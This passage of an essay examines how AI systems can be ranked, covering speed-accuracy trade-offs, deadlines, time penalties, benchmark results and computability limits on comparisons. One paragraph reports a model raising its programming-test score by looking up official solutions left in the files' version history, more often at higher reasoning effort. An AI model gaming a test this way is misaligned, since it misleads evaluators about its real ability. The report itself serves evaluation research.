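Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any weighting of tasks is arbitrary, and they also doubt that correlations between scores can justify a single scale. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Among humans, a good result on an IQ test may go along with a wider set of abilities, but a language model can beat the average person on the test and lack those abilities. An absurd mistake also doesn't show that a system is generally weak, just as optical illusions don't show that people are.

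Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations among abilities are weak. Most of these correlations are strong among the language models in the general-factor studies, which partly answers the objection. Someone who knows a model's scores on several benchmarks can make a good guess about its score on another of the same kind, so a single number is a useful summary of this group.

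It is less useful for deciding between two particular models. If scores on two tests follow bell curves with correlation r, the chance that both tests rank a random pair of models in the same order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. For the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, this is 76 percent, so the two tests would disagree about roughly one pair in four, and more often about models that are close overall.

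Oldenburg and colleagues connect the dispute to an older one about g. Realists think g is a single capacity that causes the correlations, while pluralists think it is a useful summary that may not correspond to anything in the mind. Both sides can accept all the figures above. Scores can correlate without a common capacity if each test draws on many small skills and any two tests share some of them. Language models' scores could also correlate because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and because a developer with more money can improve a model in every subject at once. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values).

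Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralism counts every strategy that works in its own surroundings as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes one system from another. But rejecting pluralism does not require a total ranking. On their account, a realist holds that there is a best way to turn given resources into performance, and can still accept that some pairs of systems cannot be ranked.

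Correlations among existing models are weak evidence about other kinds of systems. Suppose ten models score 10, 20, 30, up to 100 on a chess test, and each gets the same score on a language test. The correlation is 1. Adding one program that scores 100 at chess and 0 at language, and another that does the opposite, lowers the correlation to 0.25. Such specialists are easy to build, and Deep Blue was one. A study that includes only general-purpose language models omits them.

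Across all possible systems, benchmark scores would not correlate if each combination of answers counted once, just as earlier answers give no clue to later ones when all possible worlds have equal weight. Real systems' scores correlate because developers build only a tiny set of similar programs. When a system comes from outside that set, a high score in one ability is no longer good evidence about the others, so an evaluator has to test each ability separately.

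## Weighing speed against accuracy

B answers every question in a sixth of the time C takes, but C answers every question more accurately. A rule that counts both speed and accuracy could rank one system above another if the first is no slower and no less accurate on any question, and is faster or more accurate on at least one. Unlike the speed definition, this rule doesn't require equal answers, but the only ranking it gives among the four example systems is still B above A. B and C are incomparable, and C no longer ranks above A, because A is faster than C.

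Averaging over the questions first makes more pairs comparable. With equal weights, B takes 7.5 seconds and has a loss of 0.125, C takes 45 seconds and has 0.045, and D takes 45 seconds and has 0.0775. C now ranks above D, and B still ranks above A. B and C remain incomparable and form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of systems for which no rival is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

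The frontier lets an evaluator discard some systems without deciding how much extra accuracy would justify a longer wait. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, six models are on the frontier. Claude Haiku 4.5 is at the fast end, passing 40.2 percent of tasks in an average of 27 seconds, and Muse Spark is at the accurate end, with 82.2 percent in 121 seconds. o3 Pro is far off the frontier, since it passed only 44.5 percent and took 194 seconds, making it both slower and less accurate than Muse Spark.

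Discarding systems is risky if the evaluator ignores something that matters, such as cost. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed AI agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached the top score of 91.6 percent in almost the same time, but Astra cost $0.71 per task and Gemini $0.11. An evaluator who looked only at speed and accuracy could reject Gemini over a tiny difference in time.

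Choosing between systems on the frontier requires deciding how to trade accuracy against time. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, states that no model on its frontier is uniquely best until someone specifies this trade-off.

### Setting a deadline

The simplest way to decide which system is better is to set a time limit and ignore later answers. Suppose a missing answer counts as a probability of 0.5, which gives a squared loss of 0.25. With equal weights, the average losses are as follows.

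| Deadline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 seconds | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1375 | 0.13 |
| 60 seconds | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.0775 |

B leads at 15 seconds, ties with A at 30, and loses to both C and D at 60. The order of C and D also changes. At 30 seconds, neither has answered question 3, so C's better answer to it doesn't count yet, and D leads C because of question 1.

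A deadline suits a user who has one, such as a forecaster who has to publish at six o'clock. For anyone else it is too abrupt, because C loses to B with a deadline of 59 seconds but beats it easily with one of 60, and B gets no credit for finishing 50 seconds early. The scores also depend on the rule for missing answers. If they count as completely wrong, with a loss of 1, C's average loss at 30 seconds rises from 0.1375 to 0.5125. However, a deadline gives a score even to a system that would never have finished.

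### Putting a price on time

An evaluator can instead charge for every second. If the price is λ per second, the total cost of system X is

average loss of X + λ · average run time of X.

C's loss is 0.08 lower than B's, but C takes 37.5 seconds longer, so C wins if λ is below about 0.0021. Suppose each unit of squared loss costs a firm $100. C then saves the firm $8 per question, which is worth the wait if each second of waiting costs less than about 21 cents, or $770 an hour. C is the better choice for an office worker waiting for an answer, but B might be better when a production line is stalled.

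A constant penalty per second, λ, can also prevent a system on the frontier from ever ranking first. Suppose another system takes 30 seconds on every question and has an average loss of 0.10, so it is faster than C on average and more accurate than B. Its total penalty, including loss, is lower than B's only if λ is below 0.0011, and lower than C's only if λ is above 0.0037, so it never ranks first. With a deadline of 30 seconds, it would beat all four of the original systems.

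Some evaluators divide accuracy by time. *EmailBench* calculates percentage points of accuracy per second. GPT-5 has the highest ratio, 1.54, although Sonnet, with a ratio of 1.24, is the most accurate model. The paper calls the ratio "one preference rule, not a universal ranking". It is a poor rule for most purposes because it favours a program that instantly answers "yes" to everything.

*PRIME* (2026), which tests language models on step-by-step algorithms, divides accuracy by the logarithm of the time instead. This favours fast systems less, but the ranking can then depend on the unit of time. One of its models is 83.8 percent accurate and takes 148 milliseconds, and another is 94.3 percent accurate and takes 482 milliseconds. With the natural logarithm, the first model scores higher if the time is in milliseconds (16.8 against 15.3), but the second scores higher if it is in microseconds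 (7.2 against 7.0).

Adding a logarithmic penalty on run time to the loss avoids this problem, since a change of unit shifts every system's total by the same amount. Each doubling of run time then adds the same penalty, whether from 5 seconds to 10 or from 5 hours to 10. C takes six times as long as B on every question, which is about 2.6 doublings, so C wins if the penalty per doubling is less than 0.031. The ranking also stays the same if all the hardware becomes ten times faster, whereas with a fixed penalty per second, faster hardware would favour C.

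Logarithmic penalties have a theoretical basis in a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. The method solves any problem whose answers a program can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a share of 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and checks whatever they produce. As Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, explain, if some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in time T, the search needs at most about 2^ℓ · T. The logarithm of this bound, in base 2, is

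ℓ + log₂ T,

so an extra bit of program length costs as much as a doubling of run time. For a program of 100 bits, the factor 2^ℓ is about 10^30, which makes the search useless in practice. Levin's formula sets a rate of exchange between time and program length, but not between time and accuracy, because his search doesn't stop until it has a correct answer. The user still has to decide whether a doubling is worth 0.031.

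### Using every deadline at once

An evaluator who doesn't want to pick one deadline can plot each system's loss at every deadline and compare the curves. B's loss is never higher than A's and is sometimes lower, so B ranks above A. The curves of B and C cross at 60 seconds, so B and C are again incomparable.

Averaging each curve gives a single number, but the evaluator has to choose which deadlines to include and how much each counts. If all deadlines from zero to some maximum count equally, B has the lower average when the maximum is below about 100 seconds, and C does when it is higher. If every doubling of the deadline counts equally, C has the lower average only once the maximum reaches about 640 seconds.

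Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that works through different time scales automatically, so that it can compare agents of any speed. They call it an "anytime" test because the evaluator can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random behaviour earns 0 on average. The test works as follows:

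1. Start with the simplest kind of environment and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Let the agent act in a new environment until the time runs out, and record its average reward.
3. Make the next environment more complex if the reward was positive and simpler if it was negative, in proportion to the reward.
4. Increase the time limit by half and go back to step 2.
5. When the test ends, average the rewards from all the environments.

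A slow agent gets 0 until the time limit is long enough for it to do something. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that speed therefore matters less in a longer test, but its influence declines slowly. The first 35 environments last less than a second each, and a one-hour test has only about 53. Someone who needs a second to react would get 0 in two thirds of them. A thousand-hour test would have only about 70 environments, and half would still be too short for that person. Starting with a longer time limit would help, but the evaluator would have to decide which speeds are worth testing.

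The test also has to prevent an agent from inflating its score by acting at random until its average reward happens to be positive and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count fewer of an agent's actions the longer it stays idle. If an agent acts ten times in the first 10 seconds of a 100-second environment and then stops, only its first action counts.

### When extra time improves the answers

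A fast system can sometimes use the time it saves to become more accurate. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions in ten seconds and is right 70 percent of the time. If it tries each question three times and takes a majority vote, and its errors are independent, it is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.784.

Thirty seconds therefore raises accuracy from 70 percent to 78.4. Voting doesn't help if the three tries always make the same mistakes. If they are copies of one another on half the questions and independent on the rest, accuracy is 74.2 percent. If a system is usually wrong, voting lowers its accuracy, for example from 40 percent to 35.2. Voting wouldn't help B because, although B can answer question 1 six times while C answers it once, it gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 each time.

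Repeated tries help much more when a program can check the answers, as it can with many mathematical proofs, because only one try has to succeed. Three independent tries then raise a 70 percent chance of success to 97.3 percent, and a 40 percent chance to 78.4 percent. Achille and Soatto also calculate when to abandon a try. If a try succeeds within t seconds with probability F(t), restarting every t seconds leads to a success in at most t/F(t) seconds on average. For example, a solver that succeeds 20 percent of the time within 10 seconds and 50 percent within 60 should restart every 10 seconds, because the average time is then at most 50 seconds, while the bound for restarting every 60 seconds is 120.

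Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how accuracy relates to run time in language models it tested in 2025. Among models on the frontier, halving the error rate on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was associated with a run time 6.0 times as long. The factor was 1.7 on MATH Level 5 and 2.8 on OTIS Mock AIME, which are both mathematics tests.

On GPQA Diamond, the speed-accuracy frontier ran from GPT-3.5 Turbo (28 percent correct in 1.1 seconds) through Gemini 2.0 Flash (64 percent in 6.1 seconds) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (84 percent in 61 seconds). DeepSeek-R1 was slower and less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, taking 279 seconds to get 72 percent.

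These factors are rough because each comes from only 8 to 12 models. The 90 percent confidence interval for GPQA Diamond is 5.3 to 11.3. Providers sometimes change how fast they run a model, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model gets more time.

Later studies test this directly, since many models now let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. The table combines results from Aggarwal and colleagues with some from *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026). That paper tested whether models can read eye charts and timed them with a stopwatch. OSWorld 2.0 is a newer version of OSWorld with longer tasks.

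| Model and test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, eye charts | 64.1% in 8 s | 96.6% in 85 s |
| GPT, eye charts | 97.0% in 70 s | 93.3% in 104 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | 33.6% in 492 s | 57.6% in 268 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | 91.6% in 127 s | 91.6% in 250 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.0% in 914 s | 76.9% in 1,237 s |

More reasoning helped Grok a great deal but made GPT slower and slightly less accurate. It made Gemini 3 Flash Preview both faster and more accurate, because with little reasoning the model kept repeating actions that didn't work and needed 56 steps on average instead of 32.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained nothing from more reasoning on OSWorld, but its score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 35.3 to 59.9 percent. An evaluator should compare measured times rather than labels such as "low" and "high", because *PetriBench* (2026), a test of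 reasoning about changing systems, found that similar labels often mean very different amounts of reasoning in different model families.

A higher total score can also hide losses on individual questions. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Every model failed some tasks at its highest reasoning setting that it had solved at its lowest, so the highest setting did not rank above the lowest for any model under the accuracy definition. Much of this may be luck, because the researchers ran each task only once per setting, and in a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

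On tasks a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and raising it only if a check shows the answer is wrong. This approach did at least as well as always using the highest setting, but it needs a reliable check.

Some of the apparent gain from reasoning longer came from copying. In one programming test, the files' version history still contained the official solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol looked them up on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent.

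### Whether time belongs in the definition

Achille and Soatto argue that intelligence is about time. With unlimited time, a program can prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs until one passes a check, without having learned any mathematics. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish insight from brute force. In their theory, training helps with such problems by making the search faster. If the training data share I bits of information with the solution, the search can be up to 2^I times faster, so 20 bits can make it about a million times faster. They conclude that the right measure is the success rate per unit of time or computation.

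Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that building intelligent systems would seem easier than it is if exhaustive search counted as intelligent. But they also describe an opposing view: psychologists usually regard intelligence tests as tests of potential rather than speed, because some people seem unable to solve many hard problems however long they have. Legg and Hutter likewise left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence.

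The argument from brute force is convincing for proofs but much weaker for forecasts, since nobody can check today which forecast of tomorrow's weather is right. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems combine reasoning with uncertainty that their theory leaves out. Even for proofs, the argument justifies a time limit but not dividing success by time. Any realistic limit would stop a search through 2^1000 candidates. Dividing success by time would give a score of 0.2 to a system that solves a fifth of all problems in one second each, and 0.1 to a system that solves all of them in ten seconds each.

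The argument also doesn't determine how much time is worth. Soatto writes in *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time* that the value of time is subjective. A zebra drinking at a pond may be eaten if it stays too long, but goes thirsty if it leaves too soon. The relevant time scale is milliseconds for automated trading and centuries for some scientific discoveries, so he wants users to be able to decide how heavily to penalize time.

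### Predicting opponents with limited time

In 2011, Hibbard proposed a measure that grades a predictor by its opponents' run times instead of its own. In each round, the predictor and an opponent each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor tries to match the opponent's choice, and the opponent tries to avoid a match. The predictor *learns* the opponent if, after some finite number of rounds, it matches every time.

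An opponent that can run a copy of the predictor can always make it guess wrong, as in the guessing game described earlier, but it needs at least as much time as the predictor. If the opponents have a time limit, a predictor with enough time of its own can learn to predict any of them. In round n it simulates the first n programs on a list of all programs, finds the first one that fits the opponent's past choices and keeps to the limit, and predicts what that program would do. Each wrong program can cause at most one mistake, and only finitely many programs come before the opponent's own on the list, so the mistakes eventually stop.

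Hibbard used a fixed series of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, …, each at least as large as the one before. A predictor's score is the largest m for which it learns every opponent whose run time in round n is below f_m(n) for all large enough n. A predictor that always answers quickly can't get a high score, because an opponent within the time limit would be able to simulate it and win.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) keeps the game but calls this choice of functions somewhat arbitrary. A one-point increase in score indicates little about how much harder the opponents are, and all sufficiently strong predictors get the same infinite score. No program can calculate the score, or even determine in every case which of two predictors scores higher.

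One of their alternatives uses growth classes from computer science. A predictor belongs to class O(n²) if it learns every opponent whose run time is at most a constant times n² for large n. These classes make fine distinctions, but each predictor gets a set of classes instead of a number. Another alternative uses the infinite ordinals, matching ω to the function n, ω² to n² and ω^ω to nⁿ. Each predictor then gets a single score, and a larger gap between scores reflects a larger difference between the opponents, but the strongest predictors still tie at infinity.

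Ordinary numbers can't measure all growth rates. If the scores of functions g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on rose without limit, the function g₀(n) + g₁(n) + … + g_n(n) would need a score above every whole number, because it outgrows all of them. The same problem prevents ordinary numbers from scoring a designer who stays ahead of an endless series of better agents. Alexander and Hibbard therefore also consider measures that use hyperreal or surreal numbers, which include infinitely large quantities. Both measures make the finest distinctions, but they depend on a free ultrafilter, as the election among environments does.

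None of these versions measures how quickly a predictor learns. A predictor that makes mistakes for a billion rounds before it learns to predict an opponent can score as high as one that needs only ten rounds.

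## Which comparisons a program can settle

A program can settle every comparison among A, B, C and D because there are only four questions and every system has answered them all. But many claims cover infinitely many questions. For example, a supplier who says that B is never slower than A means on any question a customer might ask. No program can settle every claim of this kind, and how much a program can settle depends on the definition.

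### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The standard proof supposes that some program H can, and derives a contradiction:

1. Write a program D that reads the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input.
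2. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. D loops if H has answered that it halts, and halts if H has answered that it loops. Either way, H is wrong about D.

If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it until it stops. Confirming that a program will never halt is harder, because one that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. No method can do this for every program that runs forever. If one could, an evaluator could solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable, by applying the method to a program while also running it, since one of the two would eventually show whether the program halts.

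The claim "M never halts" is therefore *refutable but not confirmable*. If the claim is false, a program can show this by running M until it halts, but no program can verify the claim in every case where it is true. Still, a program that counts upwards and has no instruction to stop obviously never halts, and software tools can prove the same of many less obvious programs.

### Speed on every question

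Claims about speed have the same limit. We can build two systems from any program M. On question n, the first system simulates M for n steps and then returns a probability of 0.5. The second does the same but takes one extra step if M has halted by then. If M halts after 500 steps, the second system is slower on question 500 and every later one. If M never halts, the two systems always take equally long. A program that could determine whether the second system is ever slower than the first could therefore determine whether M halts.

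An evaluator can refute the claim that the second system is never slower than the first by timing both on question 1, question 2 and so on until the second system is slower. But no program can confirm the claim whenever it is true, because such a program could also identify every program M that never halts, which is impossible.

The speed definition also requires the higher-ranked system to be faster at least once. One example confirms this, but no program can refute it in every case where it is false, because the first system is faster than the second on some question exactly when M halts. An evaluator comparing two systems that always tie could wait forever for a difference.

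A program also cannot always confirm that two systems make the same predictions. If the second system changed its prediction instead of taking an extra step, the two would agree on every question exactly when M never halts. This is a case of Rice's theorem. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as covering every non-trivial property of what programs do. For any such property, no program can always determine whether a given program has it.

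A supplier could promise a maximum run time instead of comparing B with A. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, works out which limits a program can check for all inputs. To check a limit of five steps, an evaluator only needs to try the 63 strings of at most five 0s and 1s, because a Turing machine that stops within five steps has no time to read beyond the fifth symbol of its input. A limit of n + 1 steps for inputs of n symbols gives the machine time to read everything, and Gajser proves that no program can check this limit for every machine with several tapes. A program also cannot always determine whether a machine's run time has any fixed limit.

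A program could in principle check whether B always answers within ten seconds, because the time limit is fixed. But on a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the program might have to try every input of up to ten billion symbols.

### Accuracy on every question

For accuracy, it matters whether a program can calculate the true answers, as it can when question n is "Is n even?" Suppose one system always gives the true answer a probability of 0.7, and another gives it 0.9 if M has not halted within n steps and 0.5 if it has. The second system ranks above the first exactly when M never halts. So the claim that one system is at least as accurate as another on every question is refutable but not confirmable, like "never slower".

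The situation is worse if no program can calculate the true answers, for example if question n is "Does program n halt?" and the list of programs includes every combination of a program and an input. Suppose a cautious system always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. A bold system gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 whenever the question is about one particular program M, whatever the input, and otherwise copies the cautious system. The bold system is at least as accurate as the cautious one on every question exactly when M halts on every input. If M runs forever on some input, the bold system gives the true answer to that question a probability of only 0.1.

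No program can always refute the claim that M halts on every input, and none can always confirm it. To see why, let P be any program that takes no input, and build M from it in two ways:

- **M ignores its input and runs P.** M then halts on every input exactly when P halts. Refuting the claim about M would confirm that P never halts.
- **On input n, M runs P for n steps, then loops forever if P has halted and stops if it hasn't.** M then halts on every input exactly when P never halts. Confirming the claim about M would again confirm that P never halts.

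No method can always confirm that P never halts, so the claim about M can be neither refuted nor confirmed in general. The same is therefore true of the claim that the bold system is at least as accurate as the cautious one. *CWM* (2025), a paper about a language model for computer code, gives the intuition behind this. Watching a program for a finite time cannot show that it runs forever, and trying inputs one at a time cannot feasibly show that it halts on all of them.

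An evaluator can still compare systems on a finite list of such questions if the answers are already known. Sultan and colleagues gave language models 2,328 programs from a software-verification competition and asked whether each one halts on all inputs. About 66 percent do. The competition's scoring rules punish mistakes heavily:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "halts" | 2 |
| Correct "doesn't always halt", with a valid proof | 1 |
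| Correct "doesn't always halt", without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "doesn't always halt" | −16 |
| Wrong "halts" | −32 |

In the main comparison, the researchers took ten answers from each model and counted the verdict as "unknown" if the answers disagreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Those scores would have put these 2025 models second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. GPT-4o scored −5,145 when only one of its answers counted, so a program that always answered "unknown" would have beaten it.

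The models were much better at reaching a correct verdict than at proving it. GPT-5 gave a valid proof for only about 41 percent of the programs it correctly identified as not always halting, and Claude's share was almost the same. The test also includes only programs whose behaviour is already known, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would do on programs that nobody has been able to work out.

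### Total scores

A total score is easier to compare. Suppose the questions again have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every loss is between 0 and 1, and a program can calculate the true answers. An evaluator can go through the questions in order and stop once one system's lead exceeds the total weight of the remaining questions. A lead of 0.01 after ten questions is enough, since the remaining questions have a total weight of only about 0.00098.

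This method always finds the better system if the totals differ. If the final totals differ by d, the evaluator can stop by the time the remaining weight falls below d/2. That takes at most 8 questions for a difference of 0.01, and 21 for a difference of one millionth.

If the totals are equal, the lead never exceeds the remaining weight, so the evaluator never finishes. No other method can always detect a tie either. Suppose two systems give identical predictions, except that one makes a mistake on question n if a program M halts at exactly step n. Their totals are equal exactly when M never halts, and no method can determine that for every program. In practice, the evaluator can ignore tiny differences. After 21 questions, either one system has a lead that it cannot lose, or the totals differ by less than a millionth.

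The method needs a maximum loss. Log loss has none, so later questions could reverse any lead. The method also needs the true answers. If question 1 asks whether some program halts, the evaluator may never find out how either system did on that question, which carries half of the test's weight.

When these conditions are met, the definition that uses weights is the easiest for a program to apply. It requires the most human judgement, because someone has to choose the weights, but the evaluator can then settle every comparison except an exact tie.

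### Weights that no program can calculate

A program also has to be able to calculate the weights, which rules out those in Legg and Hutter's measure. Their weights depend on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. No program can calculate this length for every object. The proof uses strings of 0s and 1s:

1. Suppose that a program of 10,000 bits can calculate the complexity of any string.
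2. Add some instructions that go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with a complexity above 1,000,000. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer.
3. The extended program might be 11,000 bits long. It prints the string, so the string's complexity is at most 11,000, which contradicts step 2.

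An evaluator can get closer to the true complexity by running all programs side by side and noting the shortest one that has printed the string so far. But a shorter program may still be running, and deciding whether it will ever print the string is another case of the halting problem. Since shorter programs mean larger weights, any weight the evaluator calculates may be too small.

The method for total scores can still settle some comparisons with these weights. Suppose the weights found so far add up to 0.6. All the weights add up to at most 1, so at most 0.4 is missing, and a lead of more than 0.4 is final. But the true sum is less than 1, and no program can calculate exactly how much less. The evaluator's upper limit on the missing weight therefore never reaches zero, so a small lead may never be settled.

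### Finite lists and deadlines

The simplest remedy is to choose a finite list of questions. If every system answers every question and the true answers are known, a program can settle all three kinds of comparison, but the result applies only to that list. The evaluator also needs a deadline in case a system never answers.

If two systems must answer within T steps, an evaluator can check whether they always make the same predictions by trying only finitely many questions, even if there are infinitely many. A system can read at most T symbols in T steps, so it must treat all questions that begin with the same T symbols alike. But if the questions consist of 0s and 1s, there may be 2^T different beginnings to try, or about 10^30 when T is 100.

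A cleverer search might avoid trying every question. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists three standard results on how hard it is to determine whether a program accepts at least one input within T steps. An evaluator can turn a comparison into this problem by writing a program that runs both systems on a question and accepts if their predictions differ.

- If T is written as a row of T strokes, the problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.
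- If T is written in binary, the problem is *NEXP-complete*, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description. It looks harder than the first version mainly because the description is shorter. A deadline of a million steps takes a million strokes but only 20 binary digits.
- If there is no deadline, the problem is as hard as the halting problem.

"Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A deadline therefore makes an impossible task possible, but often still far too slow. It can also change the ranking, as it did for C and D.

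### Questions with answers that are easy to check

An evaluator can limit the kind of questions instead of their number. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)*, allows only questions whose answers a program can check in polynomial time. Each test consists of two programs, a problem generator and a solution checker. The generator uses random bits to produce an endless series of problems, along with secret data for marking them. The checker computes a score from the problem, the secret data and a system's answer.

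For example, the generator could multiply 97 by 101 and ask for a factor of 9797. The system may submit as many answers as it likes before it moves on, but only the last one counts. Under Smith's definition, one system is more intelligent than another if, in the long run, it scores at least as well on every test of this kind and better on some.

The longer version of the paper, *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006), defends this restriction by arguing that an evaluator cannot justify a mark to a sceptic if nobody can check the answer. Smith complains that human IQ tests often have this problem. A test may ask for the next number after 1, 3, 7 and 13, for example, and Smith gives reasons for each of 17, 19, 21 and 25 as the answer.

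Some tasks that the restriction seems to exclude can be restated to meet it. No program can always determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof, but a program can check a proposed proof of fewer than 500 pages. Similarly, "Does this program halt?" could become "Does it halt within a million steps?" Smith would also allow a task such as designing flood protection for a city, if someone states criteria that a program can check.

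Smith's test still excludes composing a good tune and building software that understands human language, because people have to judge the results. Smith accepts this limit so that the test can run without humans. The limit matters a lot to someone choosing a language model, since much of what customers want from one is writing and conversation. The test also excludes forecasting tomorrow's weather, because the problem generator cannot produce the correct answer today.

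Smith's restriction lets a program calculate every score but not the ranking. A system could lead for the first million problems and then fall behind for good. If a system answers correctly until a given program M halts and wrongly from then on, its long-run result depends on whether M ever halts, which no program can determine for every M. The ranking also covers infinitely many tests, and no single test can replace them. Smith proves that for any test, some system does as well as possible on it in the long run but scores zero on another, because it is built to recognise the other test's problems and answer them badly.

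Smith also describes a program that, in the long run, does at least as well on every test as any competitor that works in polynomial time. It searches through all possible competitors, reruns them on past problems, and uses whichever has done best so far. It can split its time evenly between searching and running the current best. But finding a competitor whose code is ℓ bits long takes time of order 2^ℓ. Smith argues that no method can avoid this in the worst case if modern ciphers are secure, because a method that could quickly find the right program could also find a secret key.

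The program only has to match its competitors, because no program can always get the highest possible score. In a test, a system could have to guess one coin toss in the first round, two in the second and so on, earning a point for a round only if all its guesses are right. Any system can expect at most one point in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), even if the test goes on forever.

### Rewards that an agent can prove

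Smith acknowledges that much of this work rediscovers ideas Hutter had already published. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter argues that because intelligence comes in degrees, the most one can hope to find is "a partial or total order relation on the set of systems". He proposes such a relation for agents that act, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* develops it further.

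Hutter's relation combines a weighted total with dominance. For each history of actions and observations, it averages an agent's expected future reward over all environments consistent with that history, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. One agent is at least as intelligent as another if its average is at least as high after every history. AIXI, which maximises this average, ranks at the top.

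No program can calculate these expected rewards exactly, because the average includes every possible environment program, and some of them may run forever without producing the next observation. Hutter therefore defines a second relation, in which each agent outputs an estimate of its future reward along with every action. One agent is "effectively" at least as intelligent as another if its estimate is at least as high after every history. A program can refute such a claim by finding a history after which the first agent's estimate is lower, but it can't confirm the claim because it can't check every history.

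An agent could rise to the top of this ranking by exaggerating its expected reward. Hutter therefore admits only agents with a formal proof that they never announce more than their true expected reward. This puts agents that announce less than their expected reward at a disadvantage. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 that can only justify announcing 0.3 ranks below an agent that has an expected reward of 0.5 and announces 0.5.

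From this relation, Hutter builds *AIXItl*, a version of AIXI that a program can run. Someone first sets a maximum program length l, a maximum time t for each action, and a length for the proofs. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Go through all strings of the chosen proof length, and keep those that prove that some program never overstates its reward.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program for up to t steps. If it hasn't finished by then, set its announced reward to 0.
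4. Take the action recommended by the program that announces the highest reward.
5. Observe what happens and return to step 3.

By the announced-reward relation, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within these limits that has a proof of the chosen length or shorter. But it needs time of order 2^l · t to choose each action. If l is only 100 bits and each program gets a microsecond, that is about 40 quadrillion years. The search for proofs in step 1 happens only once, but it typically takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. With proofs of up to 1,000 bits, the search takes about 10^307 steps.

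Hutter acknowledges other limitations. An agent may act well but need too long to justify a high estimate of its performance, or it may never overestimate its performance but lack a short enough proof of this. AIXItl can also switch programs between actions, and the new program may be unable to continue what the old one started, just as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game.

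The main obstacle to comparing two existing systems this way is proving that each one never overstates its expected reward after any possible history, which would be extremely difficult for a large neural network. An easier substitute is to ask each system to predict its own scores and check the predictions on a finite test, but this doesn't guarantee that the systems never exaggerate.

### Bets that no fast strategy can win forever

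The last remedy is to keep the hard questions but require less accuracy. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output. Such a system can revise its probabilities by computing for longer, without any new observations of the outside world.

The paper treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a system that gives the statement a probability of 0.3 buys and sells shares at 30 cents. The system is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

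Nobody knows a quick way to work out the nth digit of π for large n, but about one digit in ten seems to be a 7. If a system keeps pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader can sell it one share each time, receiving 30 cents and paying out 10 on average. Over a thousand digits, the trader makes about $200. A logical inductor can't make this mistake forever, so its probabilities for such statements approach 10 percent. They will still be far from the truth on each digit, but no fast strategy can exploit that.

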